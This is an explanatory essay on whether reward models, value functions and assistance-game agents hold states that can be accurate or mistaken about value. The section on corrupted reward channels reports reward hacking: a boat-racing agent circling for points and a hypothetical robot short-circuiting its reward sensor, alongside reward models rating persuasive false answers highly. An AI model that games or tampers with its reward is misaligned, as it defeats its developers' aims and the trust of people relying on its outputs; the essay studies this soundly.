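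Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, doubts that the approach applies to language models at all. He argues that it became credible by explaining animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when the selection is for adequate language. This objection seriously weakens the claim that a chatbot's states represent paint or chemistry, but it is less damaging to the claim that a reward model's score represents approval, because the model's training selected for approval.

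### Content from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues for looking at a system's use instead of its history. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text. The function of each part of the system is then whatever it does that contributes to the whole, even if nobody knows the part exists. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. On this account, the minerals had the function of forming those plates, although the Romans could not have conceived of them.

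The account allows for misrepresentation because a part can fail to make its contribution. It also suits interpretability researchers, who mostly want to explain how a model's parts help or hinder the job people now use it for.

The reward model's score of 0.9 is an error if developers use the model to filter out false answers, but it would be correct if a marketing department used the same network to pick out persuasive copy. This is unsurprising for a tool, but the network and its behaviour are the same in both cases, so content that depends on use is a poor explanation of that behaviour. It does explain why the system succeeds or fails at a job.

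The standard for a whole system can also differ from the standard for one of its parts. Suppose the reward model filters out most false answers by detecting fluent, well-organised prose, which is usually a good sign of truth. By the paper's definition, the state that detects good prose has the function of detecting good prose, so it is working correctly when it responds strongly to the answer about paint. The state has not misrepresented anything, even though the system has failed at its task.

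### Content from the best interpretation

Another approach attributes to a system whatever goal best predicts its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese in a maze is directed at the cheese in this sense, unlike one that wanders at random.

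Judged this way, the reward model is estimating approval, because that hypothesis predicts its scores for both true answers and persuasive false ones. But choosing the interpretation that fits best tends to leave no room for the system to be wrong, because we can always redescribe a system that seems to make mistakes about one quantity as a perfect estimator of a more complicated one. An interpreter has to accept some misfit to keep the interpretation simple, and it isn't obvious how much.

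Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property. Measuring it shows only how well an observer's model fits the system. A mouse in a maze might be looking for a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each hypothesis may predict its turns equally well. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for some may be indistinguishable from one that is just wandering.

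They don't think looking inside the system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This suggests that different networks don't encode goals in a common way, but networks can store the same solution in many different arrangements of weights, which weakens the evidence. A researcher might still find a single network's goal by studying its activations. Sorting points into two groups is also hardly a goal in the ordinary sense.

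A better reply to the objection uses the distinction between two notions of value in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026). In economics, value can be a mathematical summary of a person's choices, and nothing in her head has to correspond to the numbers. In neuroeconomics, an option's value is a quantity in her head that influences whether she picks it. The neuroeconomic claim is about mechanism and could be false, for instance if she chooses by following fixed rules.

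The same distinction applies to machines. Two programs might play identical chess, one by computing a value for each move and choosing the move with the highest value, the other by looking up every position in an enormous table. An observer who says that both are trying to win will predict both equally well. But an engineer can find the values in the first program and change its play by altering them, while the second program has no such values. Whether a system has a value state therefore doesn't depend on the observer. What the state is a value *of* may still depend on the observer, and the reply doesn't rule this out.

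*Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests one way to go further. Some systems compensate for disturbances so that an internal state keeps referring to the same thing. What they hold steady defines what would count as a broken or spoofed state, even if no designer intended it. If a reward model compared raters' approval with a check of the facts, and gave approval less weight whenever the two disagreed, that mechanism would be a reason to say that the model was estimating correctness. An ordinary reward model has no obvious mechanism of this sort, so for the answer about paint the fourth standard probably reduces to the first.

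### Reward as evidence

In textbook reinforcement learning, reward cannot be wrong for the system that receives it, because the same number both corrects the system's value estimates and is what the system is meant to maximise. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a symposium talk about natural agents such as people, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that the same thing does not fill both roles. The signals that teach an animal have to be simple and innate, like the response to high-calorie food. But if people ultimately aimed for those signals, love and science would only be means of getting more of them, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced them.

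One alternative is that reward consists in reaching one's goals. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from the fact that the natural environment doesn't supply rewards directly. The taste of an apple is a sensation, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. They propose that animals have setpoints, or desired levels of food, water and so on, and that people acquire further setpoints for things such as financial stability or moral worth. Reward is then how much closer an action brings the animal to its setpoints. Like the setting on a thermostat, a setpoint can't be inaccurate, though the animal can misjudge its distance from it.

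De Font-Reaulx objects that this leaves new goals unexplained. Someone who comes to care about proving a theorem presumably learned to care about it, but learning requires a target, and the goal was supposed to provide that target. His own view, evidentialism, is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. He compares this to vision. Light on the retina changes the brain's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, because the calorie count is also evidence about its value.

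In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step that the agent takes. The agent never observes θ. It receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | o) = P(o | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(o | θ′) P(θ′)

The sum runs over all hypotheses θ′ about basic value, so the agent's value estimate is a probability-weighted average of what they imply.

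Suppose an animal comes across an unfamiliar kind of berry. The berries are either nourishing, with a basic value of 1, or worthless, with a basic value of 0, and it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It assumes that a nourishing kind tastes sweet with probability 0.9 and a worthless kind with probability 0.3. The first berry is sweet:

P(nourishing | sweet) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

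The estimated value of the berries rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the animal becomes more inclined to eat them. If the berries are worthless, the estimate is too high, even though the animal drew the right conclusion from what it tasted. Tasting more berries will normally correct the estimate. Of ten worthless berries, about three will be sweet and seven won't. Each sweet berry multiplies the odds in favour of "nourishing" by 3, and each of the others divides them by 7, so after ten berries the probability that they are nourishing is about 1 in 30,000.

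Now suppose that a grower has bred worthless berries that are sweet nine times out of ten, but the animal still assumes that worthless berries are sweet only three times out of ten. After nine sweet berries and one that isn't, the animal's probability that they are nourishing is 0.9996. Each extra batch will tend to push the estimate further from the truth. De Font-Reaulx describes a similar failure, in which basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. Bayesian learning reaches the right answer if the agent has a good model of how signals depend on value and the evidence isn't systematically misleading. Learning rules that average the signal can also work if the signal is right on average, because random errors cancel out over time but a consistent bias remains.

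According to evidentialism, value estimates function like beliefs, since they respond to evidence about something beyond the signal. But evidentialism doesn't guarantee that there is anything for them to be right about. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We could fully explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world were holy. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value is a quantity defined by its role in regulating motivation, and that whether anything makes estimates of it accurate is a separate question. For animals, Carruthers offers adaptive value as a possible answer, since it is real whether or not anything in the animal represents it.

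### Can a system learn what to aim at?

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk at the same symposium, defends the textbook picture, in which a designer or biology has to set the reward function before learning can start. An agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes may end up with grapes through ignorance or by accident. But if it knows where its actions lead and makes no errors, it will choose cheese every time. No amount of learning will get it to swap the two numbers, because the reward function is the criterion of success, and learning only improves the agent's ways of getting reward.

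People who start with very different credences can converge on the truth if they see enough evidence, but Sripada argues that this gives no reason to expect agents with different reward functions to converge on the right aims. Credences correspond to value estimates, since experience changes both. The reward function corresponds to the standard for judging credences, such as the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. Evidence changes a Bayesian's credences but never leads him to aim at something other than accuracy. Having the agent learn its reward function through a higher-order reward function doesn't help, because the higher-order one is then fixed.

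Much of this is compatible with evidentialism. De Font-Reaulx also thinks the target never changes, only the estimates of it. Sripada himself considers an agent whose reward function is to do whatever morality requires. Its criterion is fixed, but it could be badly mistaken about what that criterion demands. He objects that a designer could just as easily have told the agent to do whatever its selfish interests require, and that no moral argument would then move it.

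What Sripada's argument does rule out is an agent that gets its aims from experience alone. Tasting the berries changed the animal's estimate, but the figures of 0.9 and 0.3 were in place beforehand, and only because of them did sweetness count in the berries' favour. If they were the other way round, the same sweet berry would have lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.25. Something has to connect signals to value before the signals can teach anything. (Whether a trained network pursues reward at all, as a goal or as evidence of one, is a separate matter.)

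### Goals as beliefs about what people want

In AI, engineers can supply the connection. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Only the human knows the parameter θ, which describes what she wants. Both players receive the reward that θ determines, so the robot does well only if it finds out what she wants and helps her get it. The robot may learn by watching her in the morning that she wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy can depend only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of θ.

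In their main example, the two players make office supplies, and the reward is

R = θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples)

The human first makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If its average estimate of θ is 0.5, it expects a reward of 45 from making only paperclips or only staples, and 50 from making both. It switches to making only paperclips once the estimate passes 5/9, or about 0.56.

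Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Acting as though the robot weren't there, she makes two paperclips. A robot that began with all values of θ equally likely, and that assumes she is acting this way, learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she had made one of each item, and the robot had understood this to mean that she was nearly indifferent, it would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.04 on her own two items and gained 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that behaving like an expert working alone isn't always the best way to teach.

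The robot's estimate of 0.75 was wrong about a definite fact, and it caused the robot to make 90 paperclips, but only in combination with the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward. A Humean would call the objective a desire and the estimate a belief, which fits how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their proposal. It also fits Sripada's account, because the criterion of success never changes. In an assistance game, therefore, most of what we would ordinarily call the robot's goal can be accurate or inaccurate, except for the small part that is the fixed objective.

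The same approach works with the second standard, the designers' intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes inverse reward design, in which the system uses the reward function its designers wrote, and the kind of problem they had in mind when they wrote it, to infer the reward function they meant. In experiments, this reduced undesirable behaviour caused by badly specified rewards.

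For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, while earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method hardly helped. Laidlaw and colleagues think this was because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time, from very noisy feedback. Their method separates the two tasks. A network predicts rewards and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose what to do.

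In simulation, a model of a human builder placed or broke about 200 blocks when working alone and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the simulated builder needed about 158 actions, and the pair completed 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others.

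The assistant could correct itself so neatly after a block was broken partly because each player had a particular house to copy, which the program had stored as the right answer. Real preferences may be vaguer, or may change as the house is built. The method also relies on a model of how people act, so an assistant with a poor model of its user will misinterpret her actions.

### When the evidence is corrupt

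*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward in each situation from the reward that the agent observes. When the two differ, pursuing the observed reward can be harmful. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In an imagined case, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

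Everitt and colleagues first show that an agent can't learn the true reward without assuming something about where the corruption lies. Any world with rewards from 0 to 1 has a mirror world in which each situation's true reward is 1 minus the original, and the corruption differs so that all observations stay the same. An agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Any policy's worst-case shortfall from the best possible result is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. The robot might decide that the shower's reward is fake and bake cakes instead, but its observations also fit a world in which the cake reward is the fake one.

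Their next result bears directly on evidentialism because it concerns an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. They make its task easier by limiting how many situations can be corrupt, making high rewards common and letting the agent move about freely. In some cases they construct, the agent still does almost as badly as possible, although one would expect it to leave the shower. Its average shortfall is 0.99 per step when 100 situations might be corrupt. Nothing it observes shows which situations are corrupt, so it stays in the situation whose observed reward seems the best sign of true reward.

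This worst case doesn't show that such agents usually fail, but it does limit one of de Font-Reaulx's claims. He suggests that a rational evidentialist agent wouldn't tamper with its own reward, because tampering would produce misleading evidence about what it cares about. That is plausible if the agent knows the evidence is misleading, but an agent that can't tell has no reason to stop.

Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about a situation while it is somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can find out what the shower is worth only by standing in it, where its sensor fails. A person's careful assessment of the shower, received in the kitchen, doesn't have this weakness. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if it can check each situation from at least one place known to be safe, or, by majority vote, from more than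 twice as many places as could be corrupt.

Assistance games have some of this protection, because the human's actions carry information about situations other than the current one. But the proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is. A human who acts irrationally in a consistent way, or a robot that consistently misreads her, can produce the same error everywhere. The answer about paint has this problem too. If the invented chemistry convinces most raters, 0.9 will still look right however many are asked. The reward model would need evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer is, such as the drying time printed on the tin.

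## Value functions as predictions that choose actions

It is hard to say whether a reward model's high score for the answer about paint is a mistake. A value function is easier to judge because it predicts something that later happens. If DQN's estimate for a move is 40 and the return averages 25, the estimate that led DQN to choose the move was too high. Value functions are therefore the best candidates in AI for states that can be accurate or inaccurate and also motivate, though this depends heavily on how the rest of the system uses the estimate.

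Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, give the standard definition, which in the notation used earlier is

V^π(s) = E_π[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s]

Here s is the starting situation, π is the policy, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen if the system follows that policy.

### Learning from the next estimate

Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate by comparing it with the next one, so a system doesn't have to wait until the end of a game to correct its estimates. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, adapts an example from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method. On Monday a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she gives 60%. She can lower the forecast she will make on similar Mondays without waiting for Saturday.

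*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the update as

new V(s) = V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and α is the step size, which sets how far to move the estimate. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the old estimate is 0.2, and the next step brings no reward but leads to a situation with an estimated value of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, the new estimate is

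0.2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.2) = 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55

The estimate has nearly tripled although no reward has arrived. If the 1 was wrong, its error has now spread to the earlier situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this use of one estimate to correct another bootstrapping. It notes that, under suitable conditions, the estimates converge on the correct values when the system keeps a separate table entry for each situation. This guarantee doesn't generally extend to neural networks, where changing one estimate also shifts others.

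### From estimate to action

DQN has the simplest design, since it takes whichever action has the highest estimate. Many other systems divide the work between an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is the value function. The critic's job is to help train the actor. After each action, the training process calculates the advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in that situation. For language models, where adding a word to a text has only one possible result, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write the advantage as

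A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The same temporal-difference error, 0.7 in the example above, both raises the critic's estimate and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action. After training, the actor can run without the critic.

A critic can also affect what the actor is able to learn. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a critic with its own network tends to bias the actor's updates in ways that make the critic's predictions easier, which affects the situations the agent visits and the data it collects. Some additions to the critic's training improved its predictions but could keep the actor from reaching the best policy.

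DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, has a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that predicts who will win from a given position. To choose a move, AlphaGo searches possible continuations and evaluates them using the value network and simulated games. A high estimate for a position several moves ahead makes the program more likely to play the move that leads there, but no single estimate determines the choice.

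### Measuring accuracy

Researchers can check an estimate directly by starting from the same situation many times, following the policy and averaging the returns. The gap between the estimate and the true value is the value error. This check is fairly easy with language models, because researchers can have the model finish the same partial answer many times.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, compared critics' predictions with actual chances of success in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used actor-critic method. Their models received a reward of 1 for solving a mathematics problem correctly and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so the value of a partial answer was its chance of ending correctly. In one case, a model followed a correct step with the false claim that an equation's only solution was x = 0. The answer's chance of ending correctly fell by 0.992, but the critic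 predicted a rise of 0.036. Across many answers, the critic predicted the direction of such changes correctly 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, about as often as guessing would.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in an answer hardly affect its chance of success, so some of these errors may be about noise. But in a separate test by Wang and colleagues, with the actor held fixed, a standard critic still scored only 51.19% on the changes that were distinguishable from noise.

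Training can still work with a critic this poor. In this set-up the advantage reduces to the final reward minus the critic's estimate, so every step of a correct answer is reinforced to some degree as long as the estimate is below 1. The critic's errors mostly affect how training divides credit between steps. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic to add up changes from step to step, its accuracy on the clearer changes rose only to 53.94%, but two models' average mathematics scores were 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than with ordinary PPO.

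Averaging many returns takes many runs of the policy, which is impossible if researchers have only old data. A common substitute is the Bellman error, which can be calculated without the true values. It is the difference between an estimate and the expected reward plus the discounted next estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed how misleading it can be. If the discount factor is 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 1, the errors on the two sides nearly cancel, and the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each estimate is instead randomly too high or too low by 1, the value error is the same size but the Bellman error averages 1. The Bellman error is also 1 if every estimate is too high by 100.

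Missing data makes errors in value estimates harder to detect. In a game that never gives any reward, all true values are 0. Suppose the data include a step from one situation to another but nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, estimates of 9 for the first situation and 10 for the second fit the data perfectly, because 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10.

Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robots. On a humanoid robot, with the noisiest data, a method that directly minimised the Bellman error had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its value estimates were off by 63% of the average true value. A method that treated each next estimate as a fixed target had a mean squared Bellman error of 483.69, but its value estimates were off by 10%.

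The Bellman error measures whether estimates are consistent with the rewards in the data and with one another. Like beliefs, estimates can be consistent and still false. But if the Bellman error is zero in every situation the policy might reach, the value error is zero too. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that the two errors were strongly correlated within each training method when tested on the policy's own behaviour.

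*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) points out that a second model trained by temporal differences to predict a value function's errors learns the Bellman error, not the distance from the truth. In *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026), the Bellman error fell relative to the size of the estimates while the system earned lower returns, and the absolute Bellman error was a better warning sign. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) notes that "temporal-difference error" can mean either the change between successive predictions or the gap between a prediction and its training target, and that the two can differ in deep networks.

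### Accurate estimates and good choices

Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a value function to produce good choices. Suppose two programs each choose between going left and going right by taking the option with the higher estimated value.

| | Left | Right | Largest error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5.0 | 4.9 | | Left is better |
| Program A's estimates | 15.0 | 14.9 | 10.0 | Left |
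| Program B's estimates | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 | Right |

Program A chooses correctly even though its estimates of both options are badly wrong, because it ranks them in the right order. Program B's estimates are nearly right, but it chooses the worse option, which is worth only 0.1 less than the better one. In general, the chosen option can be worse than the best one by at most twice the largest error in the estimates. Accurate estimates therefore limit how bad a choice can be, although a program can choose well without them.

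Program A's error would matter if someone offered it a guaranteed 8 to stop playing. It should accept, since it can get at most 5 by playing on, but it refuses because it estimates that playing on is worth 15. To explain the refusal, we have to treat the estimate as an estimate of a quantity and say how far off it is. This partly meets the demand by Schroeter and colleagues that accuracy conditions should help explain what a creature does. It also distinguishes value estimates from desires as Chalmers describes them, which may be no more than an order of preference.

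### Looking inside value functions

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the end of the level. The only reward was for getting the coin, so the value function estimated the discounted probability of finishing the level. They traced how objects on the screen contributed to this estimate and found that coins usually raised it and enemies usually lowered it.

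They also found clear misrepresentations. At one point the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single frame because the network misidentified the character, crouching against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. At another it rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved shape in the background as a coin. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the character's behaviour.

Next, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove the direction in its activations that detected buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other hazards hardly changed. The edited network could still detect buzzsaws to some extent, since the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them when the researchers made them invisible.

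This is good evidence that the network used the buzzsaw detector, but weaker evidence that the value estimate drove behaviour. The estimate and the choice of action were separate outputs of the same final layer, and the edit affected an earlier layer that fed both. The character could have run into buzzsaws because the policy no longer had information about them, regardless of any change in the estimate. Tracing contributions also doesn't fully show what the estimate responds to. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, so a network can base its estimate on either or on some combination of the two. Some agents trained on CoinRun learn to run to the right instead of going for the coin.

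Naderi and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. They then kept the critic's weights fixed and changed one thing at a time in a scene to see how the critic's value estimate changed. The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. In 95.61% of the test scenes, the estimate was higher with both a diamond and the pickaxe present than with only one or neither. A critic that merely associated diamonds with reward would not show this pattern.

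The same agent ended 69.0% of 10,000 test games by walking into lava, which its designers didn't want. In 71.84% of those cases, the critic's estimate just beforehand was negative. Naderi and colleagues call such states "depressed", but the estimates may well have been accurate. The agent received a reward of −0.1 for each point of health it lost and 0.1 for each point it regained, with no penalty for dying in lava. Late in a game, little other reward was available. At their discount factor of 0.99, losing a point of health and regaining it ten steps later has a value of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. When they added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava. The critic probably contributed to the habit during training, but a PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions.

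An actor may still contain evaluative information. When Garcin and colleagues gave the actor and critic separate networks, the critic's features held 41% more information about value than the shared features had, and the actor's held 37% more. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) looked for similar information in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Several contained a signal of whether the task would succeed, but it was very weak in one model whose features were heavily specialised for producing movements.

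Researchers have also looked for value estimates inside language models, which run without a separate critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that less than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether a model would answer correctly. When they set the most predictive 1% of units in a single layer to zero, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Removing random units had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the units they removed may just have had large activations. The drop also doesn't show that the model used those units as estimates of success, only that it needed them to reason.

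A clearer test is whether a model's choices follow the values a probe reads from its activations. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models cross a small grid with hidden obstacles. They trained a probe to estimate how far from the goal each possible move would leave the model. In 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. The activations also contained the map, so the probe may have computed some of the ranking from it, although it did well even when the best route was a detour that straight-line distance would have missed.

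Steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then learned a different direction from how activations naturally changed when the options' values changed. Adding this direction shifted choices more reliably, especially in later layers. In a simulated online shop, it raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452. These models seem to have contained accurate information about value that often did not guide their choices.

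### Evaluations, urges and assessments

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk about whether AI systems could have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, Butlin proposes two conditions for a state to evaluate something. The input condition is that the state tracks how good or bad the thing is. The output condition is that it motivates actions that amount to treating the thing as good or bad, such as continuing an activity, approaching an object, or learning to avoid a situation. A habit of turning left at a junction doesn't meet the output condition, because turning left isn't a way of treating the junction as good or bad.

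Butlin tentatively adds that an experience of this kind feeds into further processing rather than causing action directly. AlphaGo's value network fits this description well. It evaluates possible future positions, which makes the program more or less likely to choose moves that lead to them, even when it is no longer learning or receiving reward. DQN's action values come at the end of the process, and Butlin considers them "more like feelings of motivation", which he doesn't count as pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

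These verdicts are about experience, not motivational force. DQN's estimates arguably have more motivational force than AlphaGo's, because DQN chooses an action simply by comparing them. AlphaGo's estimates influence action through an intermediate step, as valence does on Carruthers's account.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes goes further and identifies a learned value function with the desires of an agent that plans using a model of the world. A separate process updates these desires to match the rewards the agent receives, but the agent chooses plans using its current desires. Until that process updates its desires, the agent can therefore keep pursuing something that no longer brings reward.

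Byrnes also describes a version in which the agent makes many learned assessments of each plan, such as how likely it is to lead to eating a lot of food. A simpler function combines these assessments into a judgement of how desirable the plan is. The food assessment therefore describes the plan, and can be wrong, while also promoting it. Byrnes thinks the brain works roughly this way and that the design could make AI systems easier to understand and control. But the same assessment counts in favour of a plan when the agent is hungry and against it when the agent is full, which suggests that its motivational effect comes partly from something other than the prediction.

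### Is it only a belief about reward?

The Humean reply about DQN can be extended to all of these designs: the estimate is a belief, and the motivation lies in whatever uses it. This seems right for Byrnes's assessment of food. It is also plausible for a critic, since the trained actor behaves the same if an engineer deletes the critic. The gap between estimate and motivation is especially clear in the language models that Luo and colleagues studied, if the probes read them correctly.

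DQN itself is harder for the Humean to explain, because its rule for choosing an action contains nothing about scores. Suppose two copies of DQN are trained, one with a reward for gaining points and the other with a reward for losing them. They will use the same rule but behave in opposite ways, because their estimates differ. If the rule is a desire, both copies have the same desire, so it doesn't explain why only one of them pursues points. The Humean can answer that both want reward and have different beliefs about how to get it. But neither the rule nor the finished program needs to represent reward as such, and each copy would keep playing the same way if the reward signal were switched off permanently.

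A person's desires move her only through mechanisms that compare options and control muscles, so the Humean needs to do more than point out that some mechanism has to read the estimate. A fairer test is whether the system can use the same state in different ways. AlphaGo's estimates come closer to plain beliefs on this test, because a search could use them to look for losing positions as well as winning ones. DQN has only one use for its estimates, like the bee in Millikan's example that uses its mark on the map only to fly to the nectar. Haas argues that the function of valuation in a mind is to guide selection. If the same is true of DQN's estimates, Millikan's theory would count them as directing the program as well as describing its prospects.

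The accuracy of DQN's estimates also depends on how the program uses them. Suppose a move brings no reward but leads to a final choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct estimate for the move is 0.9, because DQN will choose the better option. If an engineer changes the program to choose the option with the lowest estimate, it will earn nothing, and 0.9 will be wrong. The estimate resembles an intention, which predicts what a person will do partly because it leads her to do it. A critic trained to predict the results of someone else's games could produce the same number for the same move, but its estimate would be only a belief about how that player will do.

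## Reward models trained on human judgments

A reward model first learns to predict choices that people make. Developers then use its predictions to change how another network behaves.

### From choices to scores

The choices between answers that train a reward model usually come from people, but sometimes from another AI model. The reward model itself is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) present it in *RewardBench 2*, converts two scores into the probability that someone would choose answer A over answer B:

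P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty for each pair:

log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the chosen answer was ahead by 2, the penalty is 0.13. If it was behind by 2, the penalty is 2.13.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. A single score therefore can't be right or wrong by itself, unlike the 0.9 in the paint example, which predicted a share of raters. A gap of 2, however, is accurate if raters choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. By this measure, a reward model's accuracy is clearly defined, and it depends on how well the model predicts raters' choices, not on whether the answers are true.

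### What the scores drive

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, given by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, training adjusts the policy to maximise

average score − λ × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ sets how heavily this change is penalised. The policy that maximises this quantity gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/λ).

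Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and their scores differ by 2. If λ is 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, which is also the predicted share of raters who would choose it. If λ is 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their experiments, the odds in favour of that answer are about 10^17 to 1. Training normally stops long before reaching those odds, but it still produces a policy that almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, even though the scores predict that one rater in eight would choose the other.

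The reward model drives these updates but, like a critic, is usually not used after training. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to choose among samples. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If a chatbot does this while talking to a user, the scores determine what the user sees, much as DQN's estimates determine its moves. The same reward model can therefore have direct motivational force in one product but affect behaviour in another only through past training.

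### Testing reward models

The standard test measures a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as the labels, using comparisons it didn't see in training. RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, makes the test harder by giving the model one good answer and three bad ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, so guessing would score 25% on those prompts. When they published it, the highest average score was 84.1, from the open model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The same model still led the benchmark when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied it in *One Bias After Another*.

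| Domain | What settles which answer is good | Leading model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | A program checks the answer | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Majority vote, then a check by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | Written criteria, then a check by hand | 96.7 |
| Staying on topic | How the researchers produced the answers | 98.4 |
| Questions with several right answers | A check by hand | 81.2 |

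The last domain includes requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above a wrong answer.

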